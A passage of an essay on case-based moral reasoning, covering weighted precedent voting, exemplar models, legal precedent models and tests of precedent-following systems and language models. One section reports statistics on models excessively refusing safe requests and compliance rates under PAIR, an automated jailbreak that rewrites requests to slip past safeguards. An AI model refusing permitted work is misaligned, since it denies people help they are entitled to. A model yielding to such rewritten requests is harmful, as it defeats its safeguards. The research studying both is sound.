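Other examples go against the principle that if two case bases each support a verdict, they also support it when combined. Suppose a landlord wants to turn away an ethnic minority applicant with little savings. One case base contains the landlord's past refusals of minority applicants with similar savings, and people who judged these refusals one at a time found each permissible. The other contains the landlord's acceptances of majority applicants with the same savings, which the judges also found permissible,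 implying that refusing would not have been wrong. Each case base supports the verdict that the new refusal is permissible, but together they reveal discrimination, and the refusal looks forbidden.

The axiom excludes this kind of learning. *Simplicity and likelihood* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2010) discusses a similar medical example, in which either of two symptoms alone points to a common disease, but both together point to a rare one. A judge who only adds up evidence case by case will miss a pattern that appears when the cases are considered together.

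One repair is to describe the cases more fully. In their book, the economists apply this to a puzzle about coins. Coin a lands heads 11% of the time in one set of tosses and 90% in a second, while coin b lands heads 10% and 80% of the time. Coin a lands heads more often in both sets, but in the merged data it does so only 18% of the time, against 74% for coin b, because most of b's tosses are in the second set. Gilboa and Schmeidler suspect that something about the second set, such as the tossing machine, favours heads, and that the description of each toss should include it. Likewise, the description of the new refusal could include the landlord's record. This works only for someone who already suspects that the record matters.

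The axiom can also fail when the judge learns the similarity measure from the precedents. Suppose two clinics each have many precedents for treating patients with consent, all permissible, and one or two for treating them without it, all forbidden. Neither clinic has enough contrasting cases to learn that consent carries great weight, so each might approve a new treatment without consent because it resembles the approved ones in other ways. Merging the precedents might provide enough contrasting cases to raise the weight of consent and reverse the verdict. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) lists learned similarity as one of two important classes of exception to a closely related axiom. This exception is important here because learned weights were the best answer to the charge that similarity scores are circular. The axiom is most convincing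 when new precedents no longer change the weights much.

### Can many weak precedents outweigh one strong one?

The Archimedean axiom means that enough weaker precedents can always outvote a stronger one. Suppose A, at 0.80, were the only precedent for "obligatory", and the only precedents against it were copies of E, at 0.25. Four copies would outvote A in the plain sum, but it would take 11 after squaring and 33 after cubing. Under the single-nearest rule, no number of copies would outvote A.

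Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, give a moral example against the axiom. A candidate for public office has done the job well many times but has one conviction for embezzlement. A voter might reasonably reject this candidate no matter how many good performances are on record. The axiom rules this out because it would require, in their words, "that the most hideous crime be forgivable" given enough good deeds.

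In the book, Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine a doctor who follows a nearest-neighbour rule, operating if and only if the most similar past operation succeeded, no matter how many operations failed on slightly less similar patients. They count this against the rule more than against the axiom.

Both examples are persuasive. The doctor uses past operations to estimate a chance of success, and several fairly similar patients are better evidence than one very similar patient. The voter isn't estimating anything, but refuses to trade honesty for competence. A judge who thinks some moral considerations work the way honesty does for this voter can't express that in a weighted vote by giving one precedent a very large weight, because enough small weights will always exceed it. The judge has to apply the consideration as a separate rule before the vote.

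### Exemplar models in psychology

Psychologists studying how people sort objects into categories arrived at nearly the same formula. According to exemplar models, people store individual examples in memory and classify a new object by its total similarity to the stored examples of each category. The best known of these models, Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, predicts that people choose each category with probability equal to its share of the total similarity. Applied to Nora's scores, it would predict "forbidden" about 41% of the time and "obligatory" about 32%.

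In these models, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, an idea from the psychologist Roger Shepard. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses the formula s = e^(−d), where d is the distance between two items. If d is the sum of the differences on each dimension, every difference multiplies the similarity by a number below 1, so two items count as very similar only if they match on every dimension.

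Adding a steepness constant c changes the formula to s = e^(−cd). Doubling c squares every similarity, so choosing c amounts to choosing the power in Nora's vote. Suppose a precedent's distance d is the total weight of the features it lacks, which is 0.20 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.75 for E. With c = 4, "forbidden" wins by 0.465 to 0.449. With c = 5, "obligatory" wins by 0.368 to 0.356.

The evidence that people classify in this way is fairly good. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into scientific categories, and an exemplar model with few adjustable parameters fitted their answers well overall. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, wrote a program that followed Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory and compared it with people learning to classify eight objects that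 differed in shape, colour and size. The program reproduced which classifications people found hard and, once given an imperfect memory, how quickly they learned. Summed similarity fitted the human data better than averaged similarity. Similarity had to fall with distance to fit the data, but the exact exponential form didn't seem to be critical.

Other results are less favourable. Homa and colleagues (2019) trained learners on dot patterns that never repeated, and considered the results a severe challenge to exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022) responded in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*. In *Colour coded decisions*, participants valued lottery tickets whose colours had no bearing on their earnings. The colours still influenced them, but in a pattern that fitted neither case-based decision theory nor the standard theory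 of probability.

In the rock and shape experiments, the experimenters knew the right answers and could tell learners when they were wrong. People rarely get such feedback on their moral judgements. The experiments suggest that people judging from memory do something like a weighted vote, which makes it a plausible description of moral habit but doesn't establish whether the resulting verdicts are correct.

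### How many precedents to consult

The statisticians Fix and Hodges introduced nearest-neighbour rules in the early 1950s, and Cover and Hart (1967) proved the best-known theoretical result about them. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and an unlimited supply of precedents, so that the nearest one is practically identical to the new case. Suppose also that a share e of verdicts on such cases is wrong, through carelessness or because the description leaves something out. The precedent's verdict and the new case's proper verdict then disagree if exactly one of them is the exception, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). The best possible rule would err with probability e, so copying the nearest precedent errs at most twice as often. If the best rule errs 10% of the time, copying errs 18% of the time.

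A larger k reduces this kind of error. If each precedent independently has a 10% chance of having a mistaken verdict, relying on the nearest one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the nearest three reduces this to 2.8%, and of the nearest five to 0.9%. But this assumes that all five are about as similar to the new case as the first. In a small case base, a larger k means consulting less similar precedents, and if k equals the size of the case base, every new case gets whichever verdict is most common overall.

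So k should be larger when verdicts are less reliable and precedents are denser. In theory, k should grow with the case base but become an ever smaller fraction of it. A weighted vote makes the choice of k less important because precedents far down the list add little, though Nora's table shows that they can still change the verdict. The next section covers how much k matters in practice.

The guarantee also depends on having close precedents. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech's *ECE 6254* (2020) warn that the nearest neighbour may be very far away when data are scarce, particularly in high dimensions. Moral cases differ in many respects at once, so this warning is quite relevant to them.

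### Duplicates and gaps

Suppose someone adds a second precedent that is nearly identical to A, with a different cyclist and a different lunch. "Obligatory" now gets 1.60 in the weighted vote and easily beats "forbidden". Billot and colleagues point out that their formula, which turns similarity-weighted votes into probabilities, treats each repetition of a case as new information. That is reasonable for outcomes, since a second patient's recovery is more evidence for a treatment. But a second verdict on the same kind of rescue gives Nora new evidence only if whoever gave it could have reached a different one, so verdicts copied from a single ruling add no evidence beyond that ruling.

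Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, shows that a majority of equally competent experts isn't necessarily authoritative if they all rely on the same evidence, even if each judges independently. If ten judges read the same one-sided description of a rescue, their agreement does little to show that the description was fair. A cautious judge could give a group of near-duplicate precedents one shared vote, perhaps raised slightly for each independent verdict. The judge could also delete redundant precedents, which suits some methods better than others.

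Case bases are also uneven because of how people build them. Ethics committees write up troubling cases and leave out ordinary ones. If forbidden acts make up half of a case base but only a tenth of the situations a judge will meet, the vote will lean towards "forbidden". Wilson (1972) mentions an extension of nearest-neighbour rules by Patrick and Fischer for stored examples that are out of proportion to what the user will encounter. In this example, the judge would multiply each vote for "forbidden" by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and every other vote by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The true proportions are hard to know, because how often acts of a certain kind are wrong is itself a moral question. People who disagree about it will correct the same case base in different ways.

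Gaps are harder to notice than imbalances, because a vote produces a winner even when every precedent is remote. Sums of 0.04 and 0.02 have the same margin as sums of 0.80 and 0.40. Billot and colleagues concede that with a single case in memory, their formula assigns probability 1 to whatever happened in it, however little that case resembles the new one. A judge should therefore check both the margin and the *support*, meaning how similar the closest precedents are to the new case. Nora's support is high, about 0.8, so her trouble isn't a lack of relevant precedents.

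### Votes of cases and votes of people

A vote among precedents is easy to confuse with a vote among people, which researchers have also tried as a way to automate moral decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two outcomes a driverless car should choose in an unavoidable accident. The data contained about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or 14 per person. The system worked in four steps:

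1. Collect the comparisons.
2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences, based on features such as the number and ages of the victims.
3. Merge these models into one summary model.
4. For a new dilemma, use the summary model to predict how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

This system also extends old judgements to new cases, since the new dilemma may be one that no voter has ever seen. But it predicts each person's opinion separately and then gives all the predictions equal weight. In Nora's vote, a precedent's weight depends on its similarity to her case, not on how many people support it. Equal weight is a matter of fairness to voters, who could complain if they were left out. That reason doesn't apply to precedents, so merging near-duplicates isn't unfair to them.

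The choice of voting rule also matters less for Noothigattu and colleagues than for Nora. They proved that if opinions scatter around each option's typical score in the same regular way, as their statistical model assumes, the common voting rules all accept the option with the highest typical score in the summary model. Nora's precedents show no such regularity, and reasonable rules give different verdicts on them.

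The two methods share a weakness. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that using the Moral Machine as a benchmark treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. The same objection applies to a case base if its verdicts come from surveys, and weighting those verdicts by similarity doesn't answer it.

When voters split 60 to 40, they disagree about the same situation. Precedents can split 60 to 40 even if one person judged every case without hesitation, because the new situation resembles two kinds of case that deserve different treatment.

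## How precedent voting has performed in tests

Researchers have tested programs that judge by precedent on trolley-style dilemmas, Reddit comments, social media posts and refund claims. Nearly all of these tests measure how often the program gives the same answer as some group of people, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of its verdicts are morally correct. If most participants in a study thought Nora should go to her dying friend, a program that chose the hospital would lose a point, even if the participants were wrong.

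### MoralDM

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *MoralDM*, described a program that chooses between two options by applying explicit rules and precedents side by side. The rules come from psychological research on sacred values, such as not causing a death, which people refuse to trade against other goods. If neither option involves a sacred value, the rules select the option with the better results. Otherwise, they select the option that leaves the sacred value intact, which is often to do nothing, unless the difference in results is very large.

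The precedent half of the program works like this:

1. Compare the new case with every solved case, using structure mapping.
2. Drop solved cases whose similarity falls below a threshold. Also drop those where the results of the two options compare differently, for instance because they are nearly equal in one case and far apart in the other.
3. Give each remaining case one vote, and choose the option with the most votes.
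4. If there is a tie, choose the option whose supporting cases have the highest average similarity.

When the rules and the precedents disagree, the rules win. When only one of them produces an answer, the program uses that answer.

Similarity therefore decides which precedents can vote and otherwise matters only in a tie. With Nora's precedents and a threshold of 0.5, only A and B would vote, and A would win the tie, making the drive obligatory. With a threshold of 0.2, all five would vote, and the drive would be forbidden.

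One test case concerned a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year. Its funds could save 200 lives elsewhere, but the 50 would then die. Most people declined to move the funds. The computer program reached the same answer from a precedent about a food convoy in a famine, where the solution was not to redirect the trucks, although redirecting them would have saved 1,000 people while 100 others died.

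Dehghani and colleagues tested the program on 16 problems from two psychology studies, each time giving it the other problems from the same study as precedents. It matched the majority answer on 15. The precedents alone would have matched it on 14, and the rules alone on 12. The rules overrode the precedents only once, and the resulting answer matched the majority. The precedents supplied the answer to three problems where the rules gave none.

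These results favour combining the two methods, but 12 of the problems may have been easy. Blass and Forbus, who later extended the program, say they left out other dilemmas from psychological experiments because the right answer was always to do nothing. If the 12 problems were among these, a program could have done well on them by copying any precedent.

### Lookalike cases with opposite verdicts

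Blass and Forbus ran a harder test with Waldmann and Dieterich's four pairs of lookalike cases, such as the two restaurant bombs. The two cases in each pair had opposite majority verdicts, so each of the eight cases had three others with the same verdict and four with the opposite verdict, including its own lookalike. Blass and Forbus tested each case with every possible selection of the other seven as precedents.

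The aim was to find out whether a program should store individual cases, called exemplars, or merge similar cases into generalisations. A generalisation replaces particular people and things with abstract placeholders and records how often each fact occurred in the merged cases. When the program compares a generalisation with a new case, it ignores facts that were too rare. For example, merging two cases where the harm was a side effect would keep that relation but not details such as the bomb or the train.

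The program quickly picked out up to three stored items whose contents overlapped most with the new case, compared their structure with it, and tried to copy the verdict of the best match instead of holding a vote. Before it copied a verdict, a consistency check rejected any match that implied something false about the new case. If every match failed, the program searched once more and then gave up.

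Each precedent included the reason for its verdict, and the program rejected a precedent if that reason contradicted what it had already worked out about the new case. For example, throwing the bomb onto the patio was right partly because the death there was not a means of saving the others. The program could not apply this reason to throwing a guest onto the bomb, because its rules had established that the guest's death was a means. A conflicting precedent could take up the program's time but could not supply the verdict, so the program could give only the majority answer or none.

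The scores therefore measure how often the program found a usable precedent, not how well it resolved a conflict between precedents. According to the supplement by Blass and Forbus, one matching precedent was usually enough, and without one the program never found an answer. Conflicting cases reduced accuracy most when the program searched individual cases. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% with four precedents but fell to 75% with seven, because similar cases with the wrong verdict filled the few places in the search. When the program used only generalisations, its accuracy did not fall as conflicting cases were added, and it equalled that of a search through every stored case.

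Generalisations have an advantage in this test because the lookalikes shared their surface details but differed in structure. Blass and Forbus describe generalisations as behaving like "pseudo-rules", so the generalisations' success is also evidence that precedents work better once something like a principle has emerged from them. The researchers call the results preliminary, and all eight cases depend on the same distinction between means and side effects.

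### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested precedents on decisions that online communities had really made. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieve the 15 past cases whose text embeddings are closest to the new case.
2. Ask a person or a language model to mark each one as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. Take the commonest decision among the cases marked as precedents. This decision is binding, whatever the person or model thinks of the new case.

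In the second step, the judge can distinguish a case, meaning decline to follow it because of a relevant difference. Similarity of wording determines only which cases the judge considers.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. The moderators' actual decisions served as the correct answers. The second was predicting how toxic each of two groups of participants would rate social media posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. One group had seen toxic content online but had never been its target, and the other had both seen it and been its target.

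The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform, and also tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, some decisions relied on written rules, either the communities' published guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents rather than written rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
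|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |

The gains are large and, encouragingly, appear in the same four groups for both people and the language model. But some of the samples were tiny. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments and is barely statistically significant.

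The comparison also favours precedents because moderators often follow unwritten norms and may sometimes ignore their own guidelines. A method that draws on their past decisions will pick up these habits, while somebody who has only the guidelines can't. This helps in predicting what moderators will decide, but it doesn't show that their departures from the rules were justified.

Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators are lenient even when they are unsure about a comment, for instance when a story seems made up. If the moderators leave up nearly every doubtful comment, precedents may have less to clarify.

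### Binding precedents and mere examples

After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdict on the new case, and were free to ignore the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. The binding verdicts, which the researchers calculated from the same people's markings, were significantly more accurate than the rule-based ones.

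People seem to have been better at recognising which old cases resembled the new one than at predicting what the community would do about it. That would be a good reason to bind judges to the cases they select. However, Chen and Zhang tested free and binding verdicts against the written rules, not against each other, so the evidence for a difference between them is indirect. Binding is also not always the better policy. On r/AmItheAsshole, again the exception, free verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points, while binding verdicts did not beat them significantly.

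A plain nearest-neighbour vote would skip the marking and count all the retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang chart its accuracy as a reference line, but the significant gains they report are over written rules. Those gains don't show how much of the improvement came from having precedents at all and how much from someone's judgement about which ones apply. This matters in practice because retrieval and counting take almost no effort, while having someone examine 15 old cases for each new comment is a lot of work.

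The researchers also estimated how well the method would have done with fewer retrieved cases, by ignoring any selected precedent outside the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10. Accuracy usually levelled off, at around 3 or 5 cases in two of the groups, but accuracy on r/Games was still improving at 10. With only one or three cases, accuracy was erratic and sometimes dropped as cases were added. None of the differences between neighbouring sizes was statistically significant. The researchers advise against using very small numbers, partly because a community that doesn't already know the right answers cannot find its own levelling-off point.

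### What the method does with a tie

When the selected precedents split evenly, Chen and Zhang take the decision of the tied precedent closest to the new case. They acknowledge that in law such a conflict would call for "further reasoning and deliberation", and describe their rule as a simpler substitute. If the judge has marked no case as a precedent, they use the decision from the closest retrieved case.

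Suppose Nora marks A and B as precedents and sets the other three aside. Each has one vote, so A wins by its lead of 0.02 and the drive is obligatory. If she had rejected B because she thought a sprained ankle was nothing like a broken leg, the drive would also be obligatory, but with no precedent against it. Someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell whether she had found two close precedents that contradict each other.

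A tie-break like this suits a moderator with thousands of comments to review, because most mistakes do little harm and every comment needs some decision. It is less suitable when the tie itself is important information. The method could easily output the tie along with the verdict, since the votes are already counted.

Choosing the most common rating also treats toxicity ratings as unrelated labels, with 5 no closer to 4 than to 1. If five precedents are rated 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the method answers 1, although three of the five posts were at least moderately toxic.

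### Voting over 40,000 precedents

A much larger test comes from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a moderation system for posts that stir up hostility between men and women. The system assigns each post one of four risk levels by comparing it with a library of 40,000 precedents.

The system first uses a trained model to reduce each post to its topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases. The phrases are kept word for word because a summary, like an ordinary embedding, might lose the one insult that makes a post harmful. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest precedents, but each votes only if it is similar enough to the post to meet its own threshold. Lu and colleagues set the thresholds by checking which values caught harmful posts without flagging too many safe ones. A precedent whose harm is only implied tends to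 need a high threshold, because many innocent posts resemble it. The level with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties.

At best, the system reached 86.8% precision and 90.1% recall for a level of risk. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there, and recall is the share of a level's posts that the system finds. It did better than the alternatives Lu and colleagues tried, including giving a language model instructions or examples and training a model on labelled posts.

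If no precedent reaches its threshold, the system sends the post to a human reviewer. It doesn't check the margin of the vote, so a vote of eight to seven goes through just as a unanimous one does. Lu and colleagues report that no ties remained among the top levels in their evaluation, but two average similarities will almost never be exactly equal, so this is little evidence of how often the votes themselves were close.

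The company can change its policy by relabelling precedents, without retraining any model. To test this, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which received a different label after a change of policy. The system still did better than its rivals under the new labels. Accuracy here means agreement with the company's current policy, so for a fifth of the posts, a verdict that was correct under the old policy was a mistake under the new one.

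### Precedents that push the wrong way

Many systems show a language model the written rules and some similar past decisions, then let it reach its own conclusion instead of counting votes. Chen and Zhang tested this kind of freedom only with people. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined it in seven language models, using requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments.

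Yao and colleagues picked 65 borderline requests, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes refused. They then wrote near-copies of each request in which a few changed facts made the right decision clear, and showed the models three of these at a time as precedents. In one request, a guest wanted money back from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved this in three of six attempts without precedents. When it saw three similar complaints with refusals recorded, it approved none. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved all six.

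Across all the requests, this change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to about 22 points. Precedents written for a different request under the same policy had a much smaller effect, which Yao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. DeepSeek behaved rather like a weighted vote in giving closer precedents more influence, and, as in such a vote, wrong decisions in the store spread to new cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

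The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve the new request if the precedents clearly deserved approval than if they clearly deserved refusal. The gap ranged from 13 to 41 points. When the precedents involved guests who had no running water, for example, DeepSeek's response described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

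This could be a bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for weaker ones, or it could be sensible reasoning about what the new request lacks. Yao and colleagues could not tell which. A vote cannot represent it either way, because a precedent can only add weight to its own verdict. Nora's precedent B adds 0.78 to "forbidden", but she might reasonably draw the opposite lesson from it. If leaving a dying parent was wrong because the neighbour had only a sprained ankle, then it may be right to leave for a stranger with a broken leg on an empty road.

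Even correct precedents can reduce agreement with human annotators. On 39 requests for which three annotators had agreed on an answer, showing Opus 5.5 retrieved precedents with the proper decisions lowered its agreement with them by 19.7 percentage points, compared with showing it none. For GPT-6.1 Sol the drop was 15.4 points. Chen and Zhang's gains came from a different task. The refund policies were written down, and Sol already matched the annotators about 95% of the time without precedents. The Reddit moderators' standards were partly unwritten, so past decisions supplied information unavailable elsewhere.

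### Training models on cases and rules

A developer can also train a language model on cases, so that the model no longer needs to look them up. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They wanted the models to refuse harmful requests without also refusing innocent ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

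OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. Jin and colleagues compared training on such rules with training on a short general instruction plus illustrative cases. They then added case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), which uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and giving reasons, and to penalise it for complying. Training used only 500 requests.

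The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a request to get past a model's safeguards, so lower rates are better.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| Short instruction and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 76.2% |

CADA slightly reduced excessive refusals. On a test of safe requests, LLaMA answered 89.1%, up from 88.0%, and Deepthought answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. Training on cases without reinforcement learning had lowered both shares by two or three points. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

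Cases did better than detailed rules for both models, but by only 1.3 points in Deepthought. The models trained on cases also had far fewer rules to follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cases. Jin and colleagues did not apply the same reinforcement learning to detailed rules, so the further gains from CADA can't be credited to cases in particular. Putting cases in the prompt of an untrained LLaMA-3-8B did not protect it. PAIR succeeded 72% of the time with cases, 78% with detailed rules and 44% with neither.

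Training on cases also gives up an advantage of voting, which is that anyone can check which precedents produced a verdict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the related argument that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend its cases to a new one, which limits how far developers can use cases to determine its behaviour in advance.

### Who should get the kidney?

Few of these tests compare precedents with the obvious statistical alternative of estimating how much weight people give to each feature of a case. Bogaards (2023), in *Comparing Case-based Classification Models with Interpretable Machine Learning Classification Models*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, made such a comparison on the moral question of which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Bogaards compared a machine-learning model whose workings a person can inspect with a model that followed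 precedents by a stricter principle than similarity. Under that principle, a past decision settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won.

Another Utrecht thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, points out that the stricter principle leaves many cases undecided. Similarity can be used to decide them. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested both methods on more than 30,000 Dutch decisions about whether people were fit to drive, and a combination of the two was the most accurate.

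People's judgements about kidney allocation can also be an unstable target for prediction. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with twenty people about who should receive a kidney. They gave different weights to the same features, used shortcuts when a choice became complicated, were sometimes unsure of their answers and in some cases changed their minds. A program trained on someone's answers before such a change would be marked wrong for repeating them afterwards.

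Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose work inspired the machine-learning side of the Utrecht comparison, want a program to help people avoid mistakes caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. That aim calls for a different test from scoring how well the program matches a person's recorded choices. If those choices reflect a prejudice, the program should sometimes disagree with them, but each correction would lower its score.

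## Precedents that constrain instead of voting

In a weighted vote, every precedent has some weight. Under common law, by contrast, an earlier decision either binds a judge or leaves the judge free to decide otherwise, however similar the two cases may look. Legal theorists and computer scientists have built formal models of this practice, and some of them now want machines to use these models to make moral decisions.

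### Binding only the stronger case

These models describe a case by its *factors*, which are features that always count for the same side. The models therefore exclude Dancy's holism, under which a feature can change sides. In a lawsuit the sides are the plaintiff and the defendant, and in Nora's case they are helping and keeping the commitment. A decision for helping makes the drive obligatory, and a decision for the commitment forbids it. Precedents C and D have milder verdicts that belong to neither side, so Nora has to leave them out.

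| Case | Factors for helping | Factors for the commitment | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cyclist) | Needs help at once; hurt; needs a hospital | Somebody is counting on the helper | Helping |
| B (ankle) | Needs help at once; hurt | Somebody is counting on the helper; explicit promise; dying person | Commitment |
| Nora | Needs help at once; hurt; needs a hospital | Somebody is counting on the helper; explicit promise; dying person | ? |

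The result model, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander described in 1989, lets a precedent bind a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. As Morello and Ciabattoni (2025) explain in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, this comes down to two conditions:

- The new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
- The new case has no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked.

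Nora's case meets the first condition for A but not the second, because A involved no explicit promise and no dying person. It also meets only the first condition for B, because the neighbour's ankle didn't need a hospital. So neither precedent binds her, although they scored 0.80 and 0.78 for similarity and dominated the vote. B would bind her to go to her friend if the stranger had only sprained an ankle, and A would bind her to drive if she had only a lunch date to break.

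The result model needs no similarity scores or weights, which avoids much of the argument about where such numbers come from. But it leaves many cases open, and a trivial difference can free the judge from a precedent. Suppose the stranger with the sprained ankle is also carrying ice cream that will melt. This adds a small reason to help, and B contained nothing like it, so B would no longer bind the judge.

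### Ranking the reasons

The philosopher John Horty's book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) describes an alternative, the reason model, which he developed partly with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. In this model, a precedent also includes the judge's reason, which is the set of winning-side factors that the judge took to justify the decision. The judge thereby ranks this reason above every combination of opposing factors in the case. In symbols, if a judge decides a case with factors X on the basis of reason R, then U < V for every set U of losing-side factors in X and every set V of winning-side factors that includes R.

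Suppose the judge in A required the trip because the cyclist was hurt and needed a hospital. The decision then gives "hurt and needs a hospital" priority over "somebody is counting on the helper". In a new case, the helper again has a lunch date, but the cyclist has a broken wrist that needs a hospital and can wait until morning. Under the result model, A doesn't bind here because the need isn't urgent, but under the reason model it does, because urgency was not part of the judge's reason.

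Morello and Ciabattoni point out that the reason model becomes the result model again if you delete from each precedent the winning factors the judge didn't cite. The reason model thus settles more cases, but it works only if judges record their reasons, and many collections of cases contain only facts and outcomes.

Suppose the judge in B forbade leaving because of the explicit promise to a dying person. Nora can still decide either way, but the precedents limit the reasons she can give. She can't justify going to her friend merely by saying that somebody is counting on her, because in A that ranked below an injury that needs a hospital. She also can't justify the drive merely by saying that someone is hurt and needs help at once, because in B that ranked below a promise to a dying person. She has to cite the need for a hospital.

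Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time, more than they make rules. Whatever she decides will add to that ranking. If she drives because the stranger is hurt and needs a hospital, that reason will outrank a promise to a dying friend, and a later judge with the same factors on both sides will have to require the drive.

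### HYPO, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

The method of comparing cases by factors goes back to HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built in the 1980s for disputes over trade secrets. HYPO looked for past cases that shared important features with the dispute and used them to argue for one side. It then answered for the other side by pointing out differences or citing a past case that had the opposite outcome. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven designed to teach law students, described cases with simple factors, such as whether the plaintiff had taken security measures.

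Bruce McLaren applied the approach to ethics. Truth-Teller, which he developed with Ashley in the 1990s, compares two cases in which somebody must decide whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons for and against in each case, then describes which reasons the cases share and which appear in only one. SIROCCO, a later program for engineering ethics, takes a new case and suggests relevant passages from the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, along with similar cases that the society's review board has judged. An instruction to protect public safety is very abstract, so SIROCCO relies on records of how the board applied each principle to particular facts.

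Neither program gives a verdict. McLaren meant them to help people think through a problem and decide for themselves. Such a program could still help Nora, because it would identify the hospital as the main difference between her case and B, and the deathbed promise as the main difference between her case and A.

### How one contradiction blocks every decision

In the original reason model, a judge may decide a case for a given reason as long as the case base remains consistent afterwards. An *inconsistent case base* is one whose precedents imply opposite rankings of the same reasons. Nora's case base is consistent even though A and B support opposite verdicts, because they rank different reasons. A ranks an injury that needs a hospital above an ordinary commitment, and B ranks a promise to the dying above a lesser injury.

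In a sixth precedent, F, a helper broke an explicit promise to visit a dying aunt, who was counting on the visit, in order to help a neighbour with a sprained wrist. Another judge found this obligatory because the neighbour was hurt and needed help at once. F therefore ranks that reason above a promise to the dying, which is the reverse of the ranking in B.

Under the original rule, this contradiction blocks every further decision. Adding a case never removes a contradiction, so the case base will be inconsistent whatever the next judge does. Nora may not decide for helping or for the commitment, and no one may use these precedents to judge even an unrelated matter, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Real case bases contain many contradictions, so the original rule is of little use for them.

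### Canavotto's repair

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studied a repair that Horty had suggested but not worked out. Under this repair, a judge may make any decision that adds no new inconsistency. Old contradictions stay in the case base but no longer block other decisions.

Her first example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to pay income tax there instead of in their home country. There are two precedents:

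- Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there. The court decided for his home country, because of the single month.
- Mrs B also had a permanent job abroad and had spent only one month there, but she had opened a bank account as well. The court decided for her, because of the job.

The two decisions rank the job and the single month in opposite orders, so the case base is inconsistent. Mr C then applies. He has a permanent job abroad and has spent only one month there, and he still owns a house at home.

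The court has to decide for Mr C's home country. A decision for Mr C would rank his job above the single month and the house together. Mr A's case implies the opposite, since a single month alone outweighed a job. Mrs B's case doesn't help Mr C, because she owned no house at home and her job only had to outweigh the single month. A decision for Mr C would therefore create a new contradiction. A decision for the home country, citing the single month, would only repeat the ranking from Mr A's case.

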